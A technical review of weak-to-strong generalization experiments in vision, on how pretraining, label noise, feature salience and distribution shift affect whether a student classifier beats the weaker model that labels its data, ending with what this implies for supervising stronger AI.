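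The training recipe probably also helped. It included strong image augmentation, such as blending two photographs or pasting part of one into another, so the student rarely received exactly the same image twice. This makes individual labels harder to memorize and may explain why the gain remained after 100 epochs, when 5 did serious damage in the experiments by Ahn and colleagues. The labeler also output probabilities, which contain more information than single class names.

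#### Copying the labeler's features

*Vision Superalignment* also tested two methods that make the student imitate more than the labeler's answers. FitNet trains the student to match the labeler's intermediate features. RKD (relational knowledge distillation) trains it to reproduce the relationships between images in the labeler's features. On ImageNet, each method reduced the gain from 2.0 points to less than 0.7.

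The two methods did almost as much harm when the student also had the correct labels. FitNet was 1.3 points worse than ordinary training on the labeler's outputs when the student had no correct labels, and 1.1 points worse when it did. Most of the damage therefore came from imposing a weaker model's features on the student, so these results don't show that a student's own features protect it from the labeler's mistakes.

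### When fine-tuning on weak labels improves the features

Fine-tuning on imperfect labels can also make classes easier to separate. Ahn and colleagues plotted the features of ten CIFAR-100 classes in two dimensions, before and after fine-tuning four backbones. With 10% of the labels wrong, the classes formed tighter and more distinct clusters. With 90% wrong, the classes mixed together, most obviously in the masked autoencoder, whose clusters were poor to begin with. Such plots can distort distances, and the team did not report a measure like k-NN accuracy for the same features, so the plots show the direction of the change but not its size.

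Burns and colleagues measured a similar improvement in language models. On a subset of their tasks, they compared three ways of using correct labels:

| Training of the strong model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original features, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning, correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels before training a linear probe raised accuracy from 72% to 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the linear probe alone and full fine-tuning. Both probes were trained on correct labels, so the 6-point improvement must have come from the features. The weak labels had made the concept more salient even though many of them were wrong. The 78% is not a weak-to-strong result, since the last step needs correct labels, but it shows that a student's accuracy can understate how much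 its features have improved. The student's own classifier may copy mistakes that a better classifier could avoid using the same features.

In language models, Burns and colleagues found similar weak-to-strong trends with linear probing and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave better results, but probes were much faster, so they used probes to try out ideas. They also tried Kumar's remedy and low-rank updates, which restrict how much each layer can change, but neither improved on ordinary fine-tuning. If distortion of the features by a randomly initialized classifier had been the main obstacle, at least Kumar's remedy should have helped.

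It is less clear whether this similarity carries over to images. Burns and colleagues used only linear probes as ImageNet students, while the pretrained ImageNet student in *Vision Superalignment* was fully fine-tuned. Zhu, Moturu, Ahn and their colleagues compared both procedures, but none of them used labels predicted by a weaker model. A direct comparison would train one backbone, such as the DINO ViT-B/8, both ways on AlexNet's labels for images AlexNet had not seen, and measure a separate ceiling for each procedure.

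Refitting a probe with correct labels after fine-tuning would make the comparison more informative. If the new probe did better than one on the original features, AlexNet's labels would have improved the backbone, and any remaining errors in the student would come largely from its classifier. If it did worse, the labels would have damaged the features. The number of images would also matter, because with only 40 per class, as in the original experiment, a fine-tuned backbone could memorize AlexNet's mistakes much more easily than with the full training set.

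## Students that start without pretraining

If a gain required pretraining, no student that started from random weights could beat its labeler. *Vision Superalignment* includes a test of this on CIFAR-100. Besides fine-tuning the masked autoencoder, the team trained convolutional networks from random weights, using only the outputs of smaller networks as labels. All five students beat their labelers, averaged over three runs:

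| Labeler | Student | Labeler accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 | ResNet-32×4 | 72.40% | 77.92% | 79.90% | 74% |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | WRN-40-2 | 72.40% | 76.45% | 77.20% | 84% |
| MobileNet-V2 | VGG-13 | 66.85% | 72.13% | 75.26% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 66.85% | 73.32% | 80.43% | 48% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | ResNet-32×4 | 74.44% | 78.27% | 79.90% | 70% |

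VGG-13 and ResNet-50 learned from the same labeler. ResNet-50's ceiling was 5.2 points higher, but its gain was only 1.2 points larger, so it recovered a smaller share of the gap between the labeler and its ceiling (a lower PGR). The two DINO students in the original ImageNet experiment differed in the same way. Since VGG-13 and ResNet-50 were not pretrained, this pattern can arise without pretrained features.

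As in the team's ImageNet experiment, the labelers had probably trained on the same images they labeled, which would make these labels much more accurate than the labelers were on test images. The paper describes one set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, with no separate set for the labelers. The team also followed the architectures and code of earlier work on distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs and both normally train on the same images.

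If, for example, ShuffleNet-V1 labels 90% of its own training images correctly, the ResNet that learned from those labels could reach 77.9% on new images without correcting any mistakes. The labelers' probabilities may also have helped for reasons unrelated to correcting errors. When students trained on correct labels and the labeler's outputs together, four of the five scored higher than they had with correct labels alone. The apparent gains are therefore weak evidence that students can overcome a labeler's mistakes without pretraining.

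### The same network with and without pretraining

Randomly changed labels avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how many are wrong. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images with random label errors, starting from either random weights or self-supervised pretraining. The pretraining used the same CIFAR images without labels, so the student saw no extra images. After 100 epochs of pretraining, they trained the whole network on the faulty labels for 10 epochs.

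The experiments used two pretraining methods. SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, matches the features of altered copies of the same image and pushes those of different images apart. Barlow Twins also matches altered copies, but instead of pushing different images apart, it prevents the features from duplicating one another.

| Dataset | Correct labels | Random weights | SimCLR | Barlow Twins |
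|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 83.3% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 73.0% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 59.5% | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 27.3% | 57.2% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 56.2% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 41.4% | 50.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
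| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 9.7% | 23.0% | 30.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the student that started from random weights was more accurate than its labels at every error rate. With 40% of the labels correct, it gained 19.5 points. An image classifier can therefore outperform faulty labels without pretraining, at least when the errors are random.

On CIFAR-100, students became more accurate than their labels only with pretraining. With 40% of the labels correct, the student without pretraining had a ceiling of 56.2%, 16 points above the labels' accuracy, but it finished 12.6 points below that accuracy. Students pretrained with Barlow Twins finished 5.3 points above it. This pretraining raised the ceiling by 6.6 points, but it raised accuracy with these labels by 17.9. The higher ceiling can explain little more than a third of that increase, so pretraining must also have made the wrong labels harder to learn.

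Ten epochs is a short training run. The CIFAR-100 students in *Vision Superalignment* reached ceilings of 75% to 80% after 240 epochs. Stopping too soon may explain some of the disadvantage of random weights, so Szczecina and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong. The student without pretraining took longer to reach its best accuracy, then declined sharply as it learned the wrong labels. The pretrained student reached a higher accuracy and declined more slowly.

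#### Human mistakes

The advantage of pretraining was much smaller when the labeling mistakes came from people. The team repeated the comparison with labels that online workers had given the CIFAR images. About 40% of the labels in the sets used here are wrong.

| Dataset | Labels | Random weights | SimCLR | SimCLR's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 83.3% | 88.6% | 5.4 |
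| CIFAR-10 | 40% human mistakes | 72.7% | 78.7% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% random mistakes | 73.0% | 82.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Correct | 56.2% | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% human mistakes | 43.9% | 47.6% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% random mistakes | 41.4% | 50.4% | 9.0 |

With labels containing human mistakes, SimCLR's lead was only half a point larger than with correct labels, which is less than the variation of about 1 to 2 points in accuracy between runs. Its higher accuracy with correct labels can therefore explain almost all of its advantage. The comparison is slightly uneven because pretraining lasted 50 epochs for the human labels and 100 for the others, although the team found little benefit beyond 50.

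The student without pretraining also beat the human labels on CIFAR-10 by about 13 points. Its PGR was 55%, compared with 66% for the pretrained student.

#### Pretrained students with similar ceilings

Unlike earlier experiments, the same paper compares students that reach similar accuracy with correct labels but have different pretraining. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, a student that started from ImageNet-trained weights reached 89.4%, slightly better than the SimCLR student's 88.6%. With 80% of the labels randomly wrong, it reached only 33.7%, against 57.2% for the SimCLR student. In plots of the features before any training on CIFAR labels, only the SimCLR features formed clusters that matched the classes.

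This fits the claim that well-grouped features make mistakes hard to copy. But the team had replaced the network's first layer to suit small images, which may have damaged the ImageNet features. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a linear probe on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so such features normally separate these classes. The ImageNet result with 80% wrong labels also had a standard deviation of 7 points across runs.

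A comparison on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images of different kinds of land, avoids that difficulty. All the students were small vision transformers, and any pretraining used only EuroSAT images.

| Starting point | Correct labels | 40% random mistakes | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 90.0% | 83.2% | 6.8 |
| VICReg | 95.3% | 93.6% | 1.7 |
| SimMIM | 95.4% | 92.6% | 2.9 |
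| Masked autoencoder | 95.7% | 92.2% | 3.5 |
| DINO | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 |
| MSN | 97.6% | 96.2% | 1.4 |

(The paper says at one point that fine-tuning used the test set, which is probably a slip.)

VICReg, SimMIM and the masked autoencoder had ceilings within half a point of each other. VICReg, which learns by matching altered versions of an image, lost about half as much accuracy to the wrong labels as the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden pixels. SimMIM also fills in hidden pixels, and the accuracy it lost was between the other two. The copying claim predicts this order, because matching versions of an image usually groups images by class better than predicting pixels does. However, the team did not measure grouping on EuroSAT, and the differences are only a point or two.

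### How random features can filter out errors

A student without pretraining can become more accurate than its labels because it learns some patterns faster than others. Medvedev and colleagues worked out how this happens in their random-feature networks. Each unit in the untrained lower layer computes a random feature of the input, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. The labeler has few units but learns from unlimited correct labels, so its errors come entirely from having too few features. The student has far more units and trains only on the labeler's outputs.

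With enough units, the student could eventually reproduce the labeler exactly. Its misfit would then be zero, and so would its gain under the projection theorem. Any gain must therefore come from stopping training early.

The analysis divides the labeler's output into components $e_k(x)$, each with a coefficient $c_k$. The student learns each component at its own speed $\lambda_k$, which is higher for components along which its features vary more. After training for time $t$, its output is

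$$f_t(x) = \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) c_k\, e_k(x)$$

Suppose the correct output is $e_1$, while the labeler outputs $0.9\,e_1 + 0.3\,e_2$. Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If the student learns $e_1$ at speed 1 and $e_2$ at speed 0.01, its error changes as follows:

| Training time | Weight on $e_1$ | Weight on $e_2$ | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.417 |
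| 5 | 0.89 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.298 | 0.099 |

At time 5, the student has learned nearly all of the useful component and almost none of the mistake. By time 500, it has copied the mistake as well.

The result depends on the assumption that the correct answer consists of components the student learns quickly. For standard random networks, these are functions that change gradually with the input. In a simulation with 32-number inputs, a student with 16,384 units and labelers with 16 to 256 units, the student's lowest error was about 1.18 × (labeler error)^1.85. A labeler error of 0.10 would therefore correspond to a student error of about 0.017.

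Random features need to suit the task, though they don't need to come from pretraining. Raw photographs may not suit it well. A linear probe on CIFAR-10 pixels reached only 41% accuracy even with correct labels, so the most gradual functions of the pixels predict the class poorly.

#### A limit on the improvement

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that a student cannot improve on a bad labeler without limit. If always answering zero has an error of 1 and the labeler's error is $L$, the student's error is at least

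$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L} - \sqrt{1-L}\right)^2}{4} \ge \frac{3}{4}L^2$$

For a labeler error of 0.10, the student's error is at least 0.009, close to the 0.011 in the example. For a labeler error of 0.9, it is at least 0.65. Even if each student labels data for the next one, a labeler error of 0.9 leaves every student in the chain with an error of at least 0.47.

The proof relies on only two facts. Scaling down the labeler's outputs would not bring them closer to the truth, and scaling down the student's outputs would not bring them closer to the labeler's. The proof therefore also applies to students trained this way on frozen pretrained features. But its result is about squared error, which can understate a gain in accuracy.

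#### Learning new features from weak labels

Real networks also learn their lower layers. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed a two-layer convolutional student that learns its features without pretraining. The artificial images consist of patches, some containing a signal of the class and others only noise. The labeler is a linear network, which can't avoid mistakes on these images, while the student's architecture would allow it to classify them all correctly.

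When training images are scarce, the student fits the labeler's mistakes. Whether this harms its accuracy on new images depends on how many training images it has. With more of them, the student corrects labels early in training, but training too long can reverse the improvement. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that the student's test error can approach zero while the student still disagrees with many of its training labels.

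### Concepts that are hard to find from a random start

Yao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about pretraining by studying a harder problem. In their model, an input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the correct output depends on only one direction $v$ in that $d$-dimensional space. Learning the task means finding $v$. One of their examples is

$$y = z^3 - 3z, \qquad z = v \cdot x$$

If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, this output has no correlation with either $z$ or $z^2$. A student therefore can't find $v$ by looking for a linear or quadratic trend.

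Alignment measures how close the student's direction is to $v$, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for a perfect match. A random direction has an alignment of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.07 when $d = 200$. For a function like this one, the average pull toward $v$ is roughly proportional to the square of the alignment, so it is about a hundred times weaker at a random start than at an alignment of 0.7. Random variation between training examples overwhelms such a weak pull, even if every label is correct.

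The paper represents pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to $v$, the student starts where the pull is strong. Training on weak labels then moves it closer to $v$ until the labeler's errors prevent further progress. For the functions tested, the proof guarantees this only when the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of $v$, but the simulations suggest that about 50 degrees can be enough.

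In a simulation with $d = 200$, the labeler had an alignment of 0.5. A student that started at 0.1 never beat it, while students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 did. By this measure, those two students were already better than their labeler before training, like some of the zero-shot CLIP students. A separate test is more convincing because its student, with an alignment of about 0.4, started out worse than its labeler and still overtook it when the learning rate was suitable.

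The impossibility result also assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to $d$. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites earlier work in which a student starting from random weights can find $v$, but needs around $d^2$ examples for a function like the one above. With 200 dimensions, that is on the order of 40,000 examples instead of a few hundred. In this model, pretraining greatly reduces the number of labels needed, and is necessary only when labels are limited.

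#### Pretraining that narrows the search

Pretraining can help without learning the concept itself. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, pretraining narrows the relevant direction down to a smaller space of $s$ dimensions without identifying it. Training on weak labels then finds the direction with around $s^{3/2}$ examples, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has.

In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a smaller 128-dimensional space, many of the student's units reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Units that pretraining had devoted to another task kept their features. With ordinary fine-tuning on correct outputs, the student had not finished learning the task after 20 million steps, and the other task's units had already moved away from their original features.

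The weakly trained student in that comparison also received inputs concentrated in the relevant space and a transformed version of the labels, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. The theorem also requires an accurate labeler and doesn't prove that the student surpasses the labeler on the labeled task. The student's advantage is that it keeps abilities the labeler never had. The result supports the idea that weak labels can bring out a concept that pretraining has located only roughly, but it doesn't explain a gain in accuracy.

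### Gains over the course of pretraining

Yao and colleagues tested language-model snapshots from Pythia-6.9B (154 snapshots) and OLMo-7B (317). One task was to pick the more helpful of two replies, and the other was to pick the more harmless. Models with about a billion parameters labeled 4,000 examples for each task. On the helpfulness task, roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat the labeler. Accuracy then rose and eventually leveled off.

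They compared student accuracy with two measures over the first 50 snapshots. One was the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels, which indicates whether the model represents the concept as a direction in its features. The other was the model's ordinary evaluation loss. The table gives the share of variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for.

| Model | Task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
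|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Helpfulness | 66% | 37% |
| Pythia | Harmlessness | 90% | 26% |
| OLMo | Helpfulness | 44% | 45% |
| OLMo | Harmlessness | 56% | 35% |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases, but it essentially measures the student's ceiling. Probe accuracy and student accuracy also both rise as pretraining proceeds, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither affected the other. The study shows that gains appear as the features become more linearly separable, but not that a fully trained network would need pretraining to achieve them.

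Szczecina and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent experiment for images, varying the length of SimCLR pretraining. On CIFAR-10, 10 epochs of pretraining substantially improved accuracy at every rate of random label errors, and about 50 epochs gave most of the benefit. They did not measure k-NN or linear-probe accuracy at each stage, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose with grouping, linear separability or both.

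### Task difficulty and the supply of labels

The theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because in all of them a student gains when it learns the correct pattern before the labeler's mistakes during training. Medvedev and colleagues assume that random features already make this pattern easy to learn, while Yao and colleagues assume that a random start makes it almost impossible to detect with the available data. Yao and colleagues regard the two kinds of result as complementary.

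Without pretraining, a convolutional network can learn enough from CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class to become more accurate than its labels. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class, the same network needed pretraining to outperform its labels when most of them were wrong.

The ImageNet experiment by Burns and colleagues had about 40 images per class. A network that started from random weights would probably not reach AlexNet's 56.6% with so few images, even if all the labels were correct, so pretraining was probably necessary for any gain in that experiment.

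With all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, a student would have plenty of room for a gain with or without pretraining. The large transformer trained by He and colleagues exceeded 82% even from random weights, and pretraining added only 2.4 points. The CIFAR comparisons suggest that the pretrained student should lead by much more than 2.4 points if AlexNet's mistakes act like random errors, but only slightly more if they act like human mistakes.

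## Tasks where the class is not prominent in the features

ImageNet's classes are easy to find in the features of most modern backbones. Other concepts can be much harder to find, even when a linear probe trained on thousands of correct labels separates them well. A concept's salience is how easily a student can pick it out from few or poor labels. Burns and colleagues used linear-probe accuracy as one possible measure of salience, but listed how to define it well as an open question.

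Two other measures distinguish salience from linear separability. One is the accuracy a simple classifier reaches with a handful of correct labels. The other is the share of the total variation in the features that comes from the difference between the classes.

Suppose a task has two equally common classes whose average features lie a distance $2m$ apart. Within each class, the features also vary at random in $d$ directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The class's share of the variation is then

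$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + d}$$

A very simple classifier averages the features of the labeled images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. If it has $n$ labeled images per class and a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong at random, its accuracy is roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2 + \dfrac{d}{2n(1-2\rho)^2}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With unlimited labels, the accuracy approaches $\Phi(m)$, which is the ceiling. The table compares two backbones with $m = 2$:

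| | 10 directions | 768 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Class's share of the variation | 29% | 0.5% |
| Ceiling | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy, 5 correct labels per class | 96% | 67% |
| Accuracy, 50 labels per class, 30% wrong | 97% | 71% |

With labels that are 70% correct, the student gains 27 points on the backbone with 10 directions and one point on the backbone with 768. Both backbones have the same ceiling and random label mistakes, so the difference comes entirely from how prominent the class is in the features.

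A concept may not be prominent in the features for three reasons. It may be absent, in which case no number of labels will help. It may be present but faint, as in the 768-direction example, in which case more labels would eventually solve the problem. CLIP's features for QuickDraw drawings are roughly like this, since a probe needed dozens of correct labels per class to do moderately well. Or another concept may be more prominent. If nearly every cow in the training images stands on grass, and grass is more prominent in the features than cows, a student can fit the labels by learning to detect grass, and more images of cows on grass won't correct this.

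### Unfamiliar images with separable classes

The clearest failures in image classification come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. As in the ImageNet experiment, Jeon and colleagues used AlexNet as the labeler and a linear probe on DINO ViT-B/8 as the student, but on three other datasets: iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue that may include a tumor) and FMoW (satellite images of buildings and land use). AlexNet learned from correct labels for some cameras, hospitals or years, then labeled images from others. The student trained on 70% of these images, and the team tested it on another 20%.

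| Dataset | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 3.0 | 4.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.5 | −1.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 11.9 | 61.0% |

(The team averaged PGR over ten runs, so it differs slightly from the PGR of the average accuracies.)

With correct labels, the probe separated the classes almost perfectly on iWildCam and Camelyon17, and much better than on ImageNet. But it recovered less than 5% of the gap with AlexNet's labels, so separable features were not enough to close it. The labelers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points on iWildCam and 5.2 on Camelyon17, so the small gains are hard to distinguish from no gain.

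The high ceilings don't prove that the classes were prominent in the features. The team selected the training images at random, so the ceiling student probably trained on photographs from the same cameras as the test images. It could have reached high accuracy by learning which animals usually appear in front of each camera, even if the features represented the species only weakly.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that AlexNet was classifying unfamiliar images in these three tasks but not on ImageNet. Suppose the photographs from a new camera have unusual lighting, and AlexNet mistakes most of the deer in them for cattle. If DINO's features group the images partly by camera, the student can learn this mistake even if species is also prominent in the features.

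Other results from Jeon and colleagues suggest that the labels caused at least part of the failure. Their labelers differed only in their random starting points and scored within about 2 points of one another on familiar images, but diverged widely on new ones. On iWildCam, different labelers did best at different camera locations. Combining several labelers with RAVEN raised the student's accuracy to 55.5% on iWildCam, 73.5% on Camelyon17 and 31.9% on FMoW without changing the features. The iWildCam student was still 39 points below its ceiling.

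#### The same classes with corrupted photographs

The experiments on ImageNet-C keep ImageNet's 1,000 classes and change only the quality of the photographs. The student here was a probe on DINO's ResNet-50. These are some of the results with the standard AlexNet:

| Corruption | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Brightness | 42.7% | 49.0% | 58.6% | 39.6% |
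| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 39.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Low contrast | 9.2% | 10.3% | 52.0% | 2.7% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 8.9% | 30.9% | −9.0% |

(The student accuracies follow from the other figures in each row.)

The paper's count of 11 failures among 19 corruptions averages two versions of this experiment. PGR was negative for 6 corruptions when the labeler was the standard AlexNet and for 14 when the team retrained its final layer, so the number of failures depends heavily on how that layer was trained.

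The low-contrast images help separate the effect of the labeler's mistakes from that of the student's features. A ceiling of 52% means that the features still contained a good deal of class information. AlexNet labeled only 9.2% of these images correctly, but if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the correct label would have been about a hundred times as common as any wrong one. A student with reasonably well-grouped features should then have recovered much of the gap. The actual student recovered almost none, so AlexNet's mistakes were probably concentrated in a few classes that it assigned to many washed-out images.

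Repeating the ImageNet control on the camera-trap images, with random mistakes in place of AlexNet's, would show how far this explanation applies to them. If the student came close to 95%, AlexNet's mistakes would be the cause of the original failure, but if it stayed near 47%, the species would be too faint in DINO's features for the student to learn them from labels of that quality.

### Spatial relations

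ImageNet labels name the objects in a picture but don't describe how they are arranged. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated images, tests whether frozen backbones represent spatial relations between objects. With linear probes, most backbones scored close to chance. A student consisting of a linear probe on one of these backbones would be less accurate than any labeler that did much better than guessing, even if the student were trained on correct labels.

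However, the backbones did contain spatial information. A vision transformer computes separate features for each small patch of an image, then combines them into one list for the whole image. The benchmark's linear probes used only the combined list. Two other kinds of probe could give different weights to different patches, and both did better than the linear probe on every backbone. According to the benchmark paper, the patch features hold most of the spatial information, and combining them loses much of it.

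The best result came from VGGT, a backbone trained on three-dimensional geometry, with the larger of the two patch-based probes. With a linear probe, VGGT did no better than DINOv2. The strongest models scored close to the maximum on relations seen from the camera, but every model did much worse on relations seen from another point in the scene.

*Sophon* (2026) reports a more favorable result, with linear probes on DINOv2 and SigLIP classifying spatial direction with about 85% accuracy, roughly the same as probes on CLIP. This information was concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the students in most weak-to-strong experiments use the backbone's final output. A concept can therefore be almost absent from the features a student uses even when it is easy to find in other layers of the same network.

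The features seem to preserve the position of a single object better. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear function of DINOv3's 768 whole-image features accounted for 88% of the variation in the positions of objects in generated scenes. But the same network with random weights reached 66% once the researchers had tuned the probe carefully. Much of this information evidently passes through the network even without pretraining, so judging pretraining by probe accuracy alone would exaggerate its contribution.

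To count objects, the student also has to work out which patches belong to the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe could tell whether two patches belonged to the same object. The probe worked best on models from the DINO family and poorly on masked autoencoders. An ordinary linear student can't compare patches this way because it receives only one feature vector for the whole image.

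For tasks like these, a patch-based probe could make the student's maximum accuracy much higher. It could also fit more of the labeler's mistakes, because it is more flexible than a linear probe. The benefit of adding a weak labeler would depend on which effect was larger, and probe accuracy with correct labels measures only the first effect.

### Subtle cues in medical images

Pretraining can also remove a concept from the features. Methods that train a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of an image teach it to ignore whatever the alterations change. If blurring an X-ray erases the faint shadow that indicates an infection, the network learns to give the same output with and without the shadow.

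In *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining*, Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023) pretrained a ResNet-18 on medical images without labels, then trained the whole network on labels with random mistakes. On a dataset of 100,000 tissue images in nine classes, SimCLR pretraining improved accuracy at every error rate from 50% to 80%. On 27,132 chest X-rays in three classes (COVID-19, other infections and normal), it helped when 50% or 60% of the labels were wrong, but at 70% and 80% it did worse than starting from random weights. They suggest that SimCLR's alterations to the images had hidden subtle features that the network needed.

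The number of classes offers a simpler explanation. If mistakes are random, the correct label remains the most common one in its class until about 67% of the labels are wrong with three classes, and until about 89% are wrong with nine. With 70% of the labels wrong, even a student that grouped the three-class X-rays perfectly would learn the wrong class for every group. SimCLR could therefore have produced useful features for both datasets and still made the X-ray results worse. The team did not measure whether the subtle cues had disappeared from the features.

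*How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels* (Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, compared five medical datasets, using 7,000 training images and three groups of classes for each. DermNet, a collection of skin disease photographs, had the least separable classes and the lowest accuracy. It also lost the least performance to wrong labels, while the chest X-rays lost the most. A model that does badly with correct labels has less performance to lose, so this result doesn't show that low separability protects a model from label errors. The researchers also measured separability after fine-tuning the network on all five datasets, so the measurements don't show how prominent the classes were in the features after pretraining alone. Across eight methods of self-supervised pretraining, contrastive learning gave the most protection against wrong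 labels overall.

Pretraining on ordinary photographs does not necessarily discard medical detail. DINO was pretrained on ImageNet, but a linear probe trained with correct labels on its frozen features still identified tumors in Camelyon17 with 97.9% accuracy.

### When another concept is more prominent

Liu and colleagues studied the overshadowed case directly, using images in which something irrelevant, such as the background, usually matches the class. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the original training images show a bird against the background typical of its kind. The remaining 5% are the minority group, and a student that learned to recognize backgrounds instead of birds will get them wrong.

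In their mathematical model, both the labeler and the student have features that could express the correct answer exactly. The labeler's features also mix the object with several traits of the background. Let $\ell$ be the minority's share of the labeler's training images, $u$ its share of the student's, and $t$ its share of the test images. If the student's features describe the background in a way unrelated to the labeler's, and the student has plenty of weak labels, then their errors are proportional to

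$$\text{labeler: } p + S(t-\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + S(u-\ell)^2$$

Here $p - 1$ is the number of background traits mixed into the labeler's features, and $S$ measures how far apart typical and unusual backgrounds lie in those features.

With $p = 3$, $S = 30$, a labeler trained on 40% minority images and a test set with 50%, the labeler's error is 3.3. A student also trained on 40% minority images has an error of 1. A student trained on 10% has an error of 3.7, which is worse than the labeler's, and more weak labels don't close the gap. The labeler's predictions are most reliable on the mix of backgrounds in its own training images. On the 10% mix, its errors no longer average out, and the student learns the average error as if it were information about the object.

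The experiments with frozen backbones followed the same pattern on Waterbirds and three other datasets. When the labeler had learned from balanced images, the gain increased as the student's images became more balanced. When the labeler had learned from the original unbalanced images, the gain was positive if the student's images had the same imbalance, but it decreased as they became more balanced.

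The comparison of backbones suggests that plain training left useful information in the features unused. As on ImageNet-9, the team retrained students on the images they were most confident about. On Waterbirds with a balanced labeler, this increased accuracy relative to plain training by an average of 10.5% for model pairs that included DINOv2 and 3.0% for the other pairs. With an unbalanced labeler, the averages were 11.1% and 5.0%. If DINOv2 was the student in most of its pairs, as seems likely, its features could support much more accurate predictions than plain training on weak labels had produced.

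Across all the Waterbirds pairs, retraining increased average accuracy by 7% and worst-group accuracy by 21%, so the mistakes it corrected were concentrated among birds on unusual backgrounds. However, part of the method's success came from making the student's training images more like the labeler's. This happened when the labeler was biased and the student's images were balanced, because selecting confident images removed more of the minority group.

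Burns and colleagues cite other research that supports the same conclusion. Networks fine-tuned on images with misleading cues gave strongly biased answers, but their features still represented the intended concept well enough for a linear probe to find it. The hard part was getting the network to use that concept when the labels also fitted another one.

### From ImageNet to concepts that people judge poorly

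High PGR on ImageNet is encouraging for alignment only if it says something about tasks where the weak labeler is a person. The inference needs several premises:

1. Students recover a large part of the gap on ImageNet from the labels of a much less accurate model.
2. They can do this because pretraining has made the classes salient, even though it used no class labels.
3. A future model will represent concepts that people judge poorly, such as whether a complicated program is secure, with similar salience.
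4. People's mistakes about those concepts will be as hard for the model to copy as AlexNet's mistakes were for the DINO students.
5. People will judge cases that are about as familiar to them as ImageNet photographs were to AlexNet.

If all five hold, imperfect human labels could elicit much of the model's knowledge. The ImageNet experiments directly support the first, with PGRs of about 40% to 75% for plain training.

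DINO was never trained on class labels, yet students that used its features beat AlexNet, their weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues present this as a proof of concept that weak labels can draw out latent knowledge, or knowledge that a model was never explicitly trained to show. The result partly answers their own concern that language models' pretraining data contains human answers.

Latent knowledge can be easy to find. DINO's high k-NN accuracy on ImageNet means that the classes were already prominent in its features. The experiment shows that a student can recover a prominent concept that has never had a label, but it doesn't test concepts that are weakly represented or overshadowed by others.

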